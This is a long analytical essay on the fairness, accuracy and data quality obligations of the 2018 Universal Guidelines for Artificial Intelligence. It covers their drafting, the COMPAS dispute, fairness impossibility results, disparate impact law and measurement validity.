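# Fairness, Accuracy and Data Quality in the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence

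## What the Universal Guidelines are and how they were written

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (UGAI) are twelve principles, each one or two sentences long, on how public and private bodies should build and use AI systems that affect people. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, released them in Brussels on 23 October 2018. Three of the principles concern the quality of automated decisions. Under these, an institution must keep its decisions free of unfair bias, make sure they are accurate, reliable and valid, and know the origin and quality of the data behind them.

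### Authors, release and endorsements

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research centre in Washington, set up The Public Voice in 1996. The aim was to give the public a part in decisions about the future of the Internet, according to *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a notice from Kanteron Systems, one of the signatories. The Guidelines do not list their drafters. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president at the time, is the only person whose part in writing them is documented. He "helped draft" them, according to *Spring 2026 Research Group* (2026) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation that Rotenberg founded in 2020 and still directs.

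The Guidelines grew out of a dispute over who gets a say in AI policy. EPIC had campaigned for "algorithmic transparency" since 2014. In 2018 the White House held a closed meeting on AI, and EPIC responded with a petition for public comment, which three large scientific and engineering societies and nearly 100 experts joined. On 26 September the US National Science Foundation invited comments on the federal plan for AI research. The Public Voice had a draft of the Guidelines by 9 October and a final text two weeks later. EPIC submitted the final text to the Foundation on 26 October, as it recounts in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018).

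The Public Voice released the guidelines in Brussels at a symposium on AI, ethics and fundamental rights, timed to the annual conference of the world's data protection and privacy commissioners (EPIC, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels*, 2018). Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, endorsed the text there. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) also names the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov among the first signatories.

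The number of endorsers has grown since the guidelines were released. On release day EPIC counted more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries. Two days later EPIC (2018) reported over 200 individuals and 50 organisations and invited more experts to sign. Around May 2019 more than 250 experts and 60 organisations from 40 countries had endorsed the guidelines, according to Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. CAIDP reopened the text for signature on its fifth anniversary in 2023, and by 17 November of that year more than 100 further individuals had signed, bringing the total well past 300.

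The word "experts" fits some of the signatories only loosely. People signed through a web form, and the lists in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) include individuals with no affiliation, a "concerned citizen", and an organisation in Fiji under the name "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk", so it seems that nobody screened every entry. The lists also include people who know this subject very well. Solon Barocas of Cornell University co-wrote the law review article on big data and discrimination that EPIC cites in its comments, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League is known for her tests of face analysis software on darker-skinned women. No large AI developer appears among the organisations.

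EPIC has repeatedly called the Guidelines the first human rights framework for AI. That is hard to reconcile with The Public Voice's own references, which include the Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning that human rights groups had issued in May 2018. The Guidelines have a better claim to novelty in their breadth, since they cover safety, security and government scoring as well as discrimination.

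### The twelve principles

The preamble to The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) begins with decisions in employment, housing, credit, commerce and criminal sentencing. The Public Voice argues that many of the techniques used to make these decisions are opaque, so people cannot tell whether a decision was accurate, fair or even about them.

The first two principles give individuals the right (1) to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them and (2) to have a person make the final determination. The next seven oblige institutions to (3) make known who is responsible for a system; (4) ensure fairness; (5) evaluate a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and answer for its decisions; (6) ensure accuracy, reliability and validity; (7) ensure data quality; (8) assess the public safety risks of systems that control physical devices,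 and implement safety controls; and (9) secure systems against cyberattack. The next two prohibit (10) secret profiling by any institution and (11) general-purpose scores that a national government gives its citizens or residents. The last principle (12) obliges an institution to shut a system down if human control of it is no longer possible.

The exact wording of the fourth, sixth and seventh guidelines matters because their meaning depends heavily on single terms. Under the Fairness Obligation, an institution has to make sure that its AI systems neither "reflect unfair bias" nor "make impermissible discriminatory decisions". The Accuracy, Reliability, and Validity Obligations are a single sentence: "Institutions must ensure the accuracy, reliability, and validity of decisions." Under the Data Quality Obligation, institutions "must establish data provenance" (a record of where the data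 came from and how it was collected) "and assure quality and relevance for the data input into algorithms".

The fairness, accuracy and data quality guidelines are all commands with no threshold, test or exception. None makes the duty stricter when more is at stake in the decision. Anyone applying them has to look elsewhere for the detail.

### Scope, institutions and fair information practices

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), the short official commentary released with the Guidelines, limits their scope to "those systems that impact the rights of people". The Public Voice declines to define artificial intelligence, a term it finds "both broad and imprecise", and assumes only that AI involves some automated decision-making. The Guidelines can therefore apply to rule-based software as well as machine learning.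 They would cover a points formula that ranks applicants for public housing, but presumably not a neural network that sorts bolts in a factory, however advanced it is.

The duties fall on "institutions", meaning, in the memorandum, the public and private entities that develop and deploy AI systems. The Public Voice chose this word over the more familiar "organization" to stress "the permanent, ongoing nature of the obligations". This matters for the three obligations about quality. For example, a bank that tests a credit model for accuracy only before launch still has a duty to meet, because the applicants and the economy will change while the model is in use.

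The preamble to the Guidelines is slightly wider and places primary responsibility on institutions that "fund, develop, and deploy" systems. EPIC relied on the word "fund" when it wrote to the National Science Foundation, which pays for AI research. Neither document divides the work between a company that builds a system and a court or employer that buys it.

The Public Voice took the pairing of institutions with individuals from fair information practices, which are data protection rules that give duties to institutions holding personal data and rights to the people the data describe. A US government advisory committee proposed the first set in 1973. Under that code, no record system could be secret, people could find out what a record held about them and correct it, and the holder had to make sure the data were reliable for their intended use. Congress built much of this into the Privacy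 Act of 1974, which covers federal records. The memorandum's references include that act, the 1980 privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention.

The ban on secret profiling and the Data Quality Obligation clearly reflect this origin. It also explains why no individual right matches the three obligations. Suppose a faulty model turns down someone's loan application. Under the Guidelines, she may ask for the basis of the decision and insist that a person make the final one, but she has no separate right to an accurate decision. The bank has a duty to ensure accuracy whether or not she asks, and if it neglects that duty, someone other than her has to notice.

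The older model, fair information practices, fits fairness less well. It deals with records about one person, who can inspect her file and point out an error. Bias against a group usually shows only when someone compares the outcomes of many people, and a file without errors is not evidence that there was no bias.

### The memorandum, the October draft and EPIC's comments

The memorandum is the only interpretation that The Public Voice issued alongside the principles, and it covers them very unevenly. It has eight sentences on the ban on government scoring and five on the Fairness Obligation, but only two on accuracy, reliability and validity, the second of which is an instruction to interpret the terms "both independently and jointly". It has one sentence on data quality: "The Data Quality Principle follows from the preceding obligation." Its twenty or so references range from data protection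 law and professional codes to popular books such as Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, but include no technical study of how to measure bias or validity.

A draft of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 9 October and giving an address for comments, has the same twelve-part plan as the final text but different wording in many places, including all three obligations on fairness, accuracy and data. Some of the other changes are substantial. The draft included no duty to evaluate a system before deployment. It barred governments from keeping any score on citizens, while the final text bars only a "general-purpose" one. It also called for naming a system's "true operator", which the final text replaced with the institution responsible for the system.

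Comparing the two versions shows what the drafters added and dropped in a fortnight, but not why. The memorandum gives no reasons for the changes, and the drafters may have deleted a word because someone objected to it or because someone thought it redundant. EPIC dated its first list of endorsements 22 October, the day before the release, so the earliest endorsers signed before publication, and some may have read wording closer to the draft.

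EPIC's comments to the National Science Foundation of 26 October 2018 give by far the fullest reading of the Guidelines. Rotenberg signed them with Lorraine Kisselburgh, EPIC's scholar in residence, and Haley Hinkle, a clerk. EPIC asked the Foundation to adopt the Guidelines formally and to "promote and enforce" them in the research it funds, and went through the strategies of the federal AI research plan to show where each principle applied. Fairness comes up under four of the seven strategies, and accuracy and data quality under two each. The comments make these principles somewhat more specific. They say what a record of provenance should include, ask for tests in the population where a system will run, and give cases from criminal justice, hiring and policing. EPIC also concedes that systems that people develop and maintain ethically "can and should cost more" than others, and considers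 this a reason for public investment.

These comments represent EPIC's views, not those of every endorser. The American Association for the Advancement of Science endorsed twelve principles, and nothing suggests that it or any other signatory approved EPIC's examples or its account of validation. Some passages, especially on fairness, repeat the memorandum almost word for word and so have the coalition's support. The rest is the view of EPIC, which founded the coalition, written three days after the release and signed by a man who helped draft the guidelines. It is therefore good evidence of what the drafters had in mind, but much weaker evidence of what several hundred people agreed to.

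### Legal status and present promotion

The Guidelines are not binding, although they repeatedly use the word "must". They have no regulator, penalty or complaints procedure, and signing them only expresses support, mostly from academics and advocates who do not run such systems. The Public Voice acknowledged that they were not binding and called for them to be "adopted in national law and international agreements", written into ethical standards and built into the design of systems. EPIC urged governments to adopt them, and later invoked them in complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission. In November 2018 Rotenberg urged OECD member countries to endorse the Guidelines, as EPIC (2018) reported. The OECD adopted its own AI principles the following May.

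CAIDP now does most of the work of promoting the Guidelines, which is still the first goal on its list in 2026. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg both sit on its board. On the fifth anniversary, CAIDP wrote that many of the principles had entered national law and international frameworks. That may well be right, but the claim comes from the Guidelines' sponsor, and it does not distinguish between principles that legislators took from the Guidelines and principles that were already in circulation in 2018. The memorandum describes several of the principles as "well-established".

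CAIDP also publishes a yearly index that rates countries on their AI policies. Two of its staff, Yoder and Randolph (2025), summarised the 2025 edition, which covered 80 countries, in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*. They found a "near-global consensus" on transparency, accountability and fairness, but wrote that implementation and enforcement remained the main difficulties. They also named the Guidelines among the frameworks that figure prominently in the evaluation. The policy recommendations in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) include a "Termination Obligation", a phrase from the Guidelines' twelfth principle, but do not mention accuracy or data quality.

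The 2026 edition, which CAIDP presented in Washington in April, covers 90 countries. Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, reported its conclusion that global progress is "real but fragile". He cited as progress the 45 countries that had signed or ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the first binding one, and major new laws in five countries within a year. He cited as a setback the United States, which fell to the third of the index's five tiers after the Trump administration withdrew from international commitments on AI. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggested that lawmaking by individual states may have helped the country rank even that high.

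The index is a rough measure of whether countries have adopted the three obligations. None of its twelve metrics covers endorsement of the Guidelines, accuracy or data quality. The closest metric is whether a country has implemented the OECD principles, which cover fairness and robustness in general terms. Canada is in the top tier even though its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed in Parliament, and Rotenberg attributes the ranking to existing strengths rather than to any comprehensive AI law.

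## Unfair bias and impermissible discrimination

The Fairness Obligation forbids only "unfair" bias and "impermissible" discrimination. The October draft qualified discrimination but not bias, requiring that AI systems "not reflect bias or make impermissible discriminatory decisions". The Public Voice added "unfair" in the final text.

The extra word "unfair" changes what an institution has to do. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one town and 50% from another. If any systematic difference counts as bias, the lender breaches the draft. Under the final text, it may keep the difference unless it is unfair. This makes the obligation possible to meet, but it also lets the lender defend itself by admitting the bias and denying that it is unfair.

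### Dwork's objection

Before the release, Rotenberg asked several groups for input on the one-page text, including EPIC's advisory board. One adviser, the Microsoft computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, discussed fairness in algorithms with EPIC's staff. EPIC's undated account of the meeting quotes the obligation without the word "unfair", so they were probably discussing a draft. Dwork told the staff that it is hard to ask for a fair algorithm "because there is no source of ground truth". A model's predictions of loan defaults can be checked against whether each borrower repays, but no later event shows whether it was fair to refuse someone a loan.

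Rotenberg suggested that this might be a reason to leave such decisions to people. Dwork disagreed. She thought AI systems were little worse than human decision-makers, and said that "something can be useful without being perfect". She favoured testing systems and finding out why two similar people get very different results when they differ in one minor factor, such as their region.

EPIC's account does not connect her objection with the later change of wording, and the change does not resolve it. Under the word "unfair", an institution still needs a standard for separating acceptable bias from unacceptable bias, and has to find that standard itself.

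### The argument in the memorandum

In the memorandum, The Public Voice defended the obligation with this argument:

1. All automated systems make decisions that reflect bias and discrimination.
2. Such decisions should not be "normatively unfair", meaning wrong by some moral or social standard.
3. What is unfair or impermissible has no simple answer and often depends on context.
4. An assessment of "objective outcomes alone" is therefore not sufficient. Institutions must also assess "normative consequences", including those that existed before the system and those that it may amplify.

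The first premise is plausible only if "discrimination" means drawing distinctions, as any system that ranks loan applicants must do. If the word has its usual legal meaning, wrongful treatment of a protected group, the premise is a sweeping factual claim for which The Public Voice gave no evidence. It would also make the obligation impossible to meet, because every system would already be in breach. But the obligation uses "discriminatory" as a criticism, so the word changes meaning between the premise and the obligation.

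The argument still holds despite this shift in meaning, because the second premise separates wrongful cases from the rest. But the first premise loses its force as an accusation if "discrimination" means only telling cases apart. EPIC restated the premise three times in its comments to the National Science Foundation and once left out "and discrimination", though that may have been an accident.

The phrase "objective outcomes alone" is also ambiguous. It may mean that statistics about results, such as approval rates by race, are not enough to determine whether a system is unfair, because someone has to judge which differences matter. It may also mean that accurate predictions do not by themselves make a system fair. For example, if a district is poor partly because lenders avoided it for decades, a model that correctly predicts more defaults there still prolongs the harm.

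The mention of consequences that "preexist" a system suggests that The Public Voice had accurate but harmful systems in mind. EPIC's examples, Amazon's recruiting tool and a risk score that was almost twice as likely to falsely label black defendants as high risk, fit either reading. The second example is an outcome statistic, so EPIC clearly considered outcomes relevant. The choice of reading affects how an institution can respond to criticism. If accuracy is not enough, the institution cannot defend a system by showing that it is accurate, but if statistics are not enough, it may be able to dismiss damaging approval rates as mere outcomes.

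### The dispute over COMPAS

EPIC's courtroom example comes from the best-known fairness dispute of the period. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, derives the scores from 137 questions, none of them about race. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the tool was biased against black defendants.

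For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It matched the scores to criminal records, looked for new arrests within two years, and counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The results cover 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white ones. Among those who were arrested again, it had given low scores to 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white ones.

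Northpointe reanalysed the data and "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias, according to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, a summary on the website that now markets Northpointe's products. Northpointe's case rested largely on predictive parity, the condition that a flag is right equally often in every group. ProPublica's own figures nearly meet this condition. Among those the tool flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

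The two sides therefore agreed on much of the arithmetic but disagreed about which number measures fairness. A defendant who is not going to reoffend might want to know how likely the tool is to flag him anyway, which is what ProPublica's error rates measure. Northpointe's figure gives a judge the likelihood that a person flagged by the tool will reoffend.

EPIC relied on ProPublica's findings without mentioning Northpointe's reply, and at one point misdescribed those findings. It wrote that the algorithm "overestimated the rate at which black defendants would reoffend". If it had done so relative to white defendants, flagged black defendants should have reoffended less often than flagged white defendants, but they reoffended slightly more often.

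### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied everyone by building a somewhat better tool. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that predictive parity and equal error rates are incompatible when the groups have different base rates and the tool makes mistakes. Her proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

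Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1−p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

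Consider two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool with a PPV and TPR of 0.6 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of people who have the outcome. But people without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The institution could equalize these rates by wrongly flagging 320 people in group B instead of 80, but then only 120 of the 440 flags in that group, or 27%, would be correct.

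In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and TPR, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72%, against 52% of white reoffenders). The theorem shows why some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable, but it doesn't account for the full size of the gap.

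Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
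- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. This is because calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. If people with the outcome have an average score of x and people without it have an average score of y, then px + (1−p)y = p. Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

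Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can nearly meet all three fairness conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so leaving decisions to people, as Rotenberg suggests, would not avoid the conflict between the conditions.

All these calculations assume that the recorded outcome is accurate. ProPublica counted new arrests rather than new crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ partly for that reason, and a tool can look well calibrated while reproducing the pattern of policing. The Public Voice wanted institutions to assess pre-existing consequences of this kind.

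### Can an institution "ensure" fairness?

The theorems rule out satisfying several fairness measures at once, but the Fairness Obligation can still be met because it does not specify a measure. A court service could choose equal false positive rates, give its reasons, and meet that standard, while another could choose predictive parity with equal justification. ProPublica and Northpointe, which disagreed in 2016 about whether COMPAS was fair, could both have endorsed the obligation then without changing their positions.

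The choice of fairness measure should depend partly on what happens to people flagged as high-risk. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra penalty of 12 months, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than comparable white defendants. If a high score instead brought help with housing or drug treatment, these black defendants would receive more help on average. An institution can therefore make a system fairer by changing what it does with the scores, even when it cannot equalise every error rate.

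This supports the view that statistics alone do not settle fairness. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", but her work also shows how much statistics contribute to judging it. The memorandum cites no such work, although EPIC had a connection to research on algorithmic discrimination. Andrew Selbst, who wrote about the subject with Barocas, was once EPIC's scholar in residence, according to *Andrew Selbst*, a speaker biography from Analytics Frontiers.

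Other guidelines of the time were often just as open-ended. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of AI principles, including the Universal Guidelines, and found justice or fairness in 68 of them. Only transparency was more common, appearing in 73. However, their category of justice and fairness includes consistency, equality, diversity, access and redress as well as the avoidance of bias, and the documents differed widely in what they meant and recommended. Private companies referred to discrimination much less than to fairness or bias, perhaps because people can sue for discrimination.

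The Toronto Declaration, which Jobin and colleagues list under Access Now and Amnesty International, is narrower and presents non-discrimination as a right. Existing human rights law, including decisions about which distinctions are wrongful, supports that right. "Unfair bias" has no comparable body of law behind it, but the term can cover harms outside the protected categories, such as when a model treats people badly because they live in a remote village.

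### What "impermissible" adds

"Impermissible" refers to existing rules. US law has two main concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision-maker directly considers a forbidden characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when "facially neutral conduct has a discriminatory effect" (*Big Data and Discrimination*, 2019). *Executive Order 14281*, a briefing by the law firm Taft, gives the example of a high school diploma requirement for a job, which could exclude more people from some groups than from others. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

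Disparate impact is usually the more relevant concept for machine learning, because the discrimination is seldom deliberate. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, called it the "best doctrinal hope" for people whom data mining harms, but doubted that it would help many of them. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the federal employment commission, sets out the steps of a case. The applicant shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

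The employer's defence is strong when its model predicts well. Barocas and Selbst described how the company Evolv found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would leave. Because many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also stand in for race. Evolv dropped the factor, while other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst thought that the law deals poorly with models that are "too good" in this way, since their accuracy helps to justify them. If The Public Voice meant that accuracy is not enough, such a model might be permissible and still violate the Guidelines' rule against unfair bias.

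In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone points out that an institution must ignore protected characteristics to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact, so the two aims can conflict. For example, a court that set a higher threshold for black defendants to equalise false positive rates would be using race directly. Cofone proposes resolving this conflict by altering the training data before a model learns from it.

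### How the law has moved

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". All agencies must give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the attorney general must repeal or amend those under Title VI, which covers racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The Leadership Conference's critical analysis, *Trump's Executive Order*, notes that these agencies include the Federal Trade Commission, which received EPIC's complaints. The attorney general must also consider whether federal authority overrides state laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive order targets disparate impact liability*.

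An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII remains, and applicants can still sue under it. But a federal agency is now much less likely to bring the case for them.

Colorado has changed course as well. In 2024 it passed a law to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", with duties for developers, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The state never implemented that law and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new act, on automated decision-making technology, is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan explained in November in *A view from DC* (2026).

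It is not yet clear how strictly Colorado will enforce the act. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the office had not defined the phrase and that the promise was not binding. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had suspended enforcement, but six weeks later Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the deadline.

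An employer in Denver might use a hiring model that rejects a disproportionate number of black applicants, although nobody intended it. In December 2026, a rejected applicant can sue under Title VII, but federal agencies have instructions to prioritize other cases, and Colorado's new act does not yet apply. The Public Voice did not specify whether "impermissible" in the Guidelines refers to what statutes prohibit, what authorities actually enforce, or human rights norms that hold regardless of either, so it is unclear whether the term covers the model's decisions.

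## Accuracy, reliability and validity of decisions

The sixth guideline requires decisions to be accurate, reliable and valid, but The Public Voice did not define these terms. Because the memorandum requires them to be read "both independently and jointly", an institution has three duties and breaches the guideline if it fails in any one. Separate duties make sense only if a system can have one quality without the others. Measurement theory, which social scientists use to judge tests and surveys, explains how this can happen.

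### What the terms mean

Social scientists often infer things they can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a family's social status, from things they can, such as test scores or income. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that software for scoring people works the same way. It traces many of the harms such software causes to a mismatch between what an institution wants to know and what it measures.

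In the simplest model, a measurement is a sum:

measured value = true value + systematic error + random error

The systematic error stays the same when someone repeats the measurement, and the random error changes. Random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error a problem of validity, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges. Applied to decisions, the three terms mean:

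- Reliability: similar cases get similar outputs, including at different times.
- Validity: the output measures what the institution says it measures, in the population where the institution uses it.
- Accuracy: the outputs match the truth, or come close to it.

A good bathroom scale measures weight accurately and reliably. If a doctor uses it to measure body fat, the results are not valid, because the doctor will wrongly class a muscular athlete as fat.

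Institutions seldom know the true values that a system is meant to estimate, so they measure its accuracy by comparing its outputs with a record, such as arrests or medical bills. A system can match the record and still be wrong about what the record stands for. Accuracy measured against the true values would also cover reliability and validity. The average squared error equals the square of the systematic error plus the variance of the random error, so when the average is small, both kinds of error are small.

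Accuracy, reliability and validity also depend on each other, which may be what The Public Voice meant by "jointly". Jacobs and Wallach note that unreliable scores make validity harder to assess. They divide validity into seven aspects, from whether the scores look plausible to the social consequences of using them, and insist that it is always a matter of degree. An institution therefore cannot "ensure" validity by passing a single test.

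### Accuracy: COMPAS against untrained people

In its comments to the National Science Foundation, EPIC cited a finding that COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of the fairness dispute, did no better than "random volunteers recruited from the internet". The finding comes from Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They gave 400 people short descriptions of real defendants from ProPublica's data and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They also built a model of their own that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* gives these results:

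| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Volunteers, on average | 63% |
| Volunteers, answers pooled | 67% |
| COMPAS (137 features) | 65% |
| Model with two features | 67% |

In a statement that Gizmodo Australia quoted, the maker of COMPAS wrote that the study confirmed "the valid performance of the COMPAS risk model". It cited a score of 0.70 on a common measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5. However, the score is evidence of accuracy, not validity. COMPAS, like ProPublica, counts new arrests rather than new crimes, so even a perfect score would only show that it predicts arrests.

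Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the experiment gave the volunteers advantages that judges lack. The volunteers saw only facts known to predict reoffending, while a judge has to find these in a thick file. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. COMPAS also outperformed the individual volunteers by a small but statistically significant margin.

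*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under the original conditions, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, close to the original result. But when participants received no feedback and were asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants had a new arrest, they were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. EPIC's claim about volunteers therefore holds for the conditions of one experiment, which were unlike those of a court.

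These objections do not apply to the comparison with the two-feature model, because it does not involve human volunteers. Lin and colleagues fitted their own simple model to the facts that the volunteers saw, and it scored 68% on the original task and equalled COMPAS on violent crime. A court that pays for a secret formula with 137 inputs might reasonably ask how much the other 135 improve its predictions.

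These figures also show why a duty to ensure accuracy means little without a baseline. A rule predicting that nobody will reoffend would match the 89% for violent crime. In the original data, 48% of defendants were arrested again, so the same rule would score 52% for rearrests overall, and the 65% for COMPAS is a real but modest improvement. Since the Guidelines set no threshold, an institution could report either the 89% or the 65% and claim to have complied.

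### Validity: a health score that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

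The score was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted what each patient would cost. Its predictions were equally accurate for black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper on the same problem. A developer who checked only this accuracy, even separately by race, would have found nothing wrong.

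Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The reason was unequal access to care, which leads hospitals and insurers to spend less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Across the whole sample, black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. Correcting the disparity would have raised the black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

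Chicago Booth reported that the manufacturer found the same bias when it checked data on over 3.5 million patients from across the country. Together with the researchers, it then developed a version that predicted both costs and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%). They did this by changing what the software predicted, without a better prediction method.

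This is the clearest case for treating validity as a separate duty. The score would also breach the Fairness Obligation, but a critic would first have to argue which differences between groups are unfair. Under the validity duty, the critic would only have to show that the score measured spending when the hospital wanted to measure need.

### Reliability and the lost duty of replicability

Suppose a city uses a language model to decide which of 1,000 applicants qualify for emergency housing. An auditor runs the same files through the system on Monday and again on Thursday. Each time it decides 800 cases correctly, an accuracy of 80%. The errors fall at random, so if the two runs are independent, 640 applicants get the right answer twice, 40 get the wrong answer twice, and 320 get different answers on the two days.

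The system is unreliable, since nearly a third of the applicants could get a different outcome on a different day. The overall accuracy figure would not show this. The system has no systematic error, because the majority answer over many runs would be right for almost everyone.

Jacobs and Wallach give two real examples. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model of teacher effectiveness. A teacher's effectiveness is unlikely to change that much in a year. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window. If a claimant was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall into one window, and the system would treat her as earning £2,000 a month. It recorded each payment correctly, but its estimate of her income depended on when she had applied.

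The October draft went further than the final text, requiring institutions to ensure the "accuracy, reliability, validity, and replicability of decisions". The Public Voice dropped replicability within two weeks, perhaps because it seemed to repeat reliability. The two overlap, but replicability usually means that someone else can repeat a procedure and get the same result. The city in the example could make its system reliable by fixing it to always give the same answer, yet still refuse to let anyone outside check it.

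To make decisions replicable, the city would have to keep each applicant's file as it stood on the day of the decision, keep the version of the model used, and give an outsider access to both. The sixth guideline in the final text requires none of this. The right to transparency partly makes up for the omission, because an individual can ask for the factors and logic behind the decision about her, but that is not enough to rerun the system on a thousand files. Dressel and Farid had to build their own model partly because the maker of COMPAS would not disclose its formula, as Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) explains. The draft would have given them a stronger argument for access.

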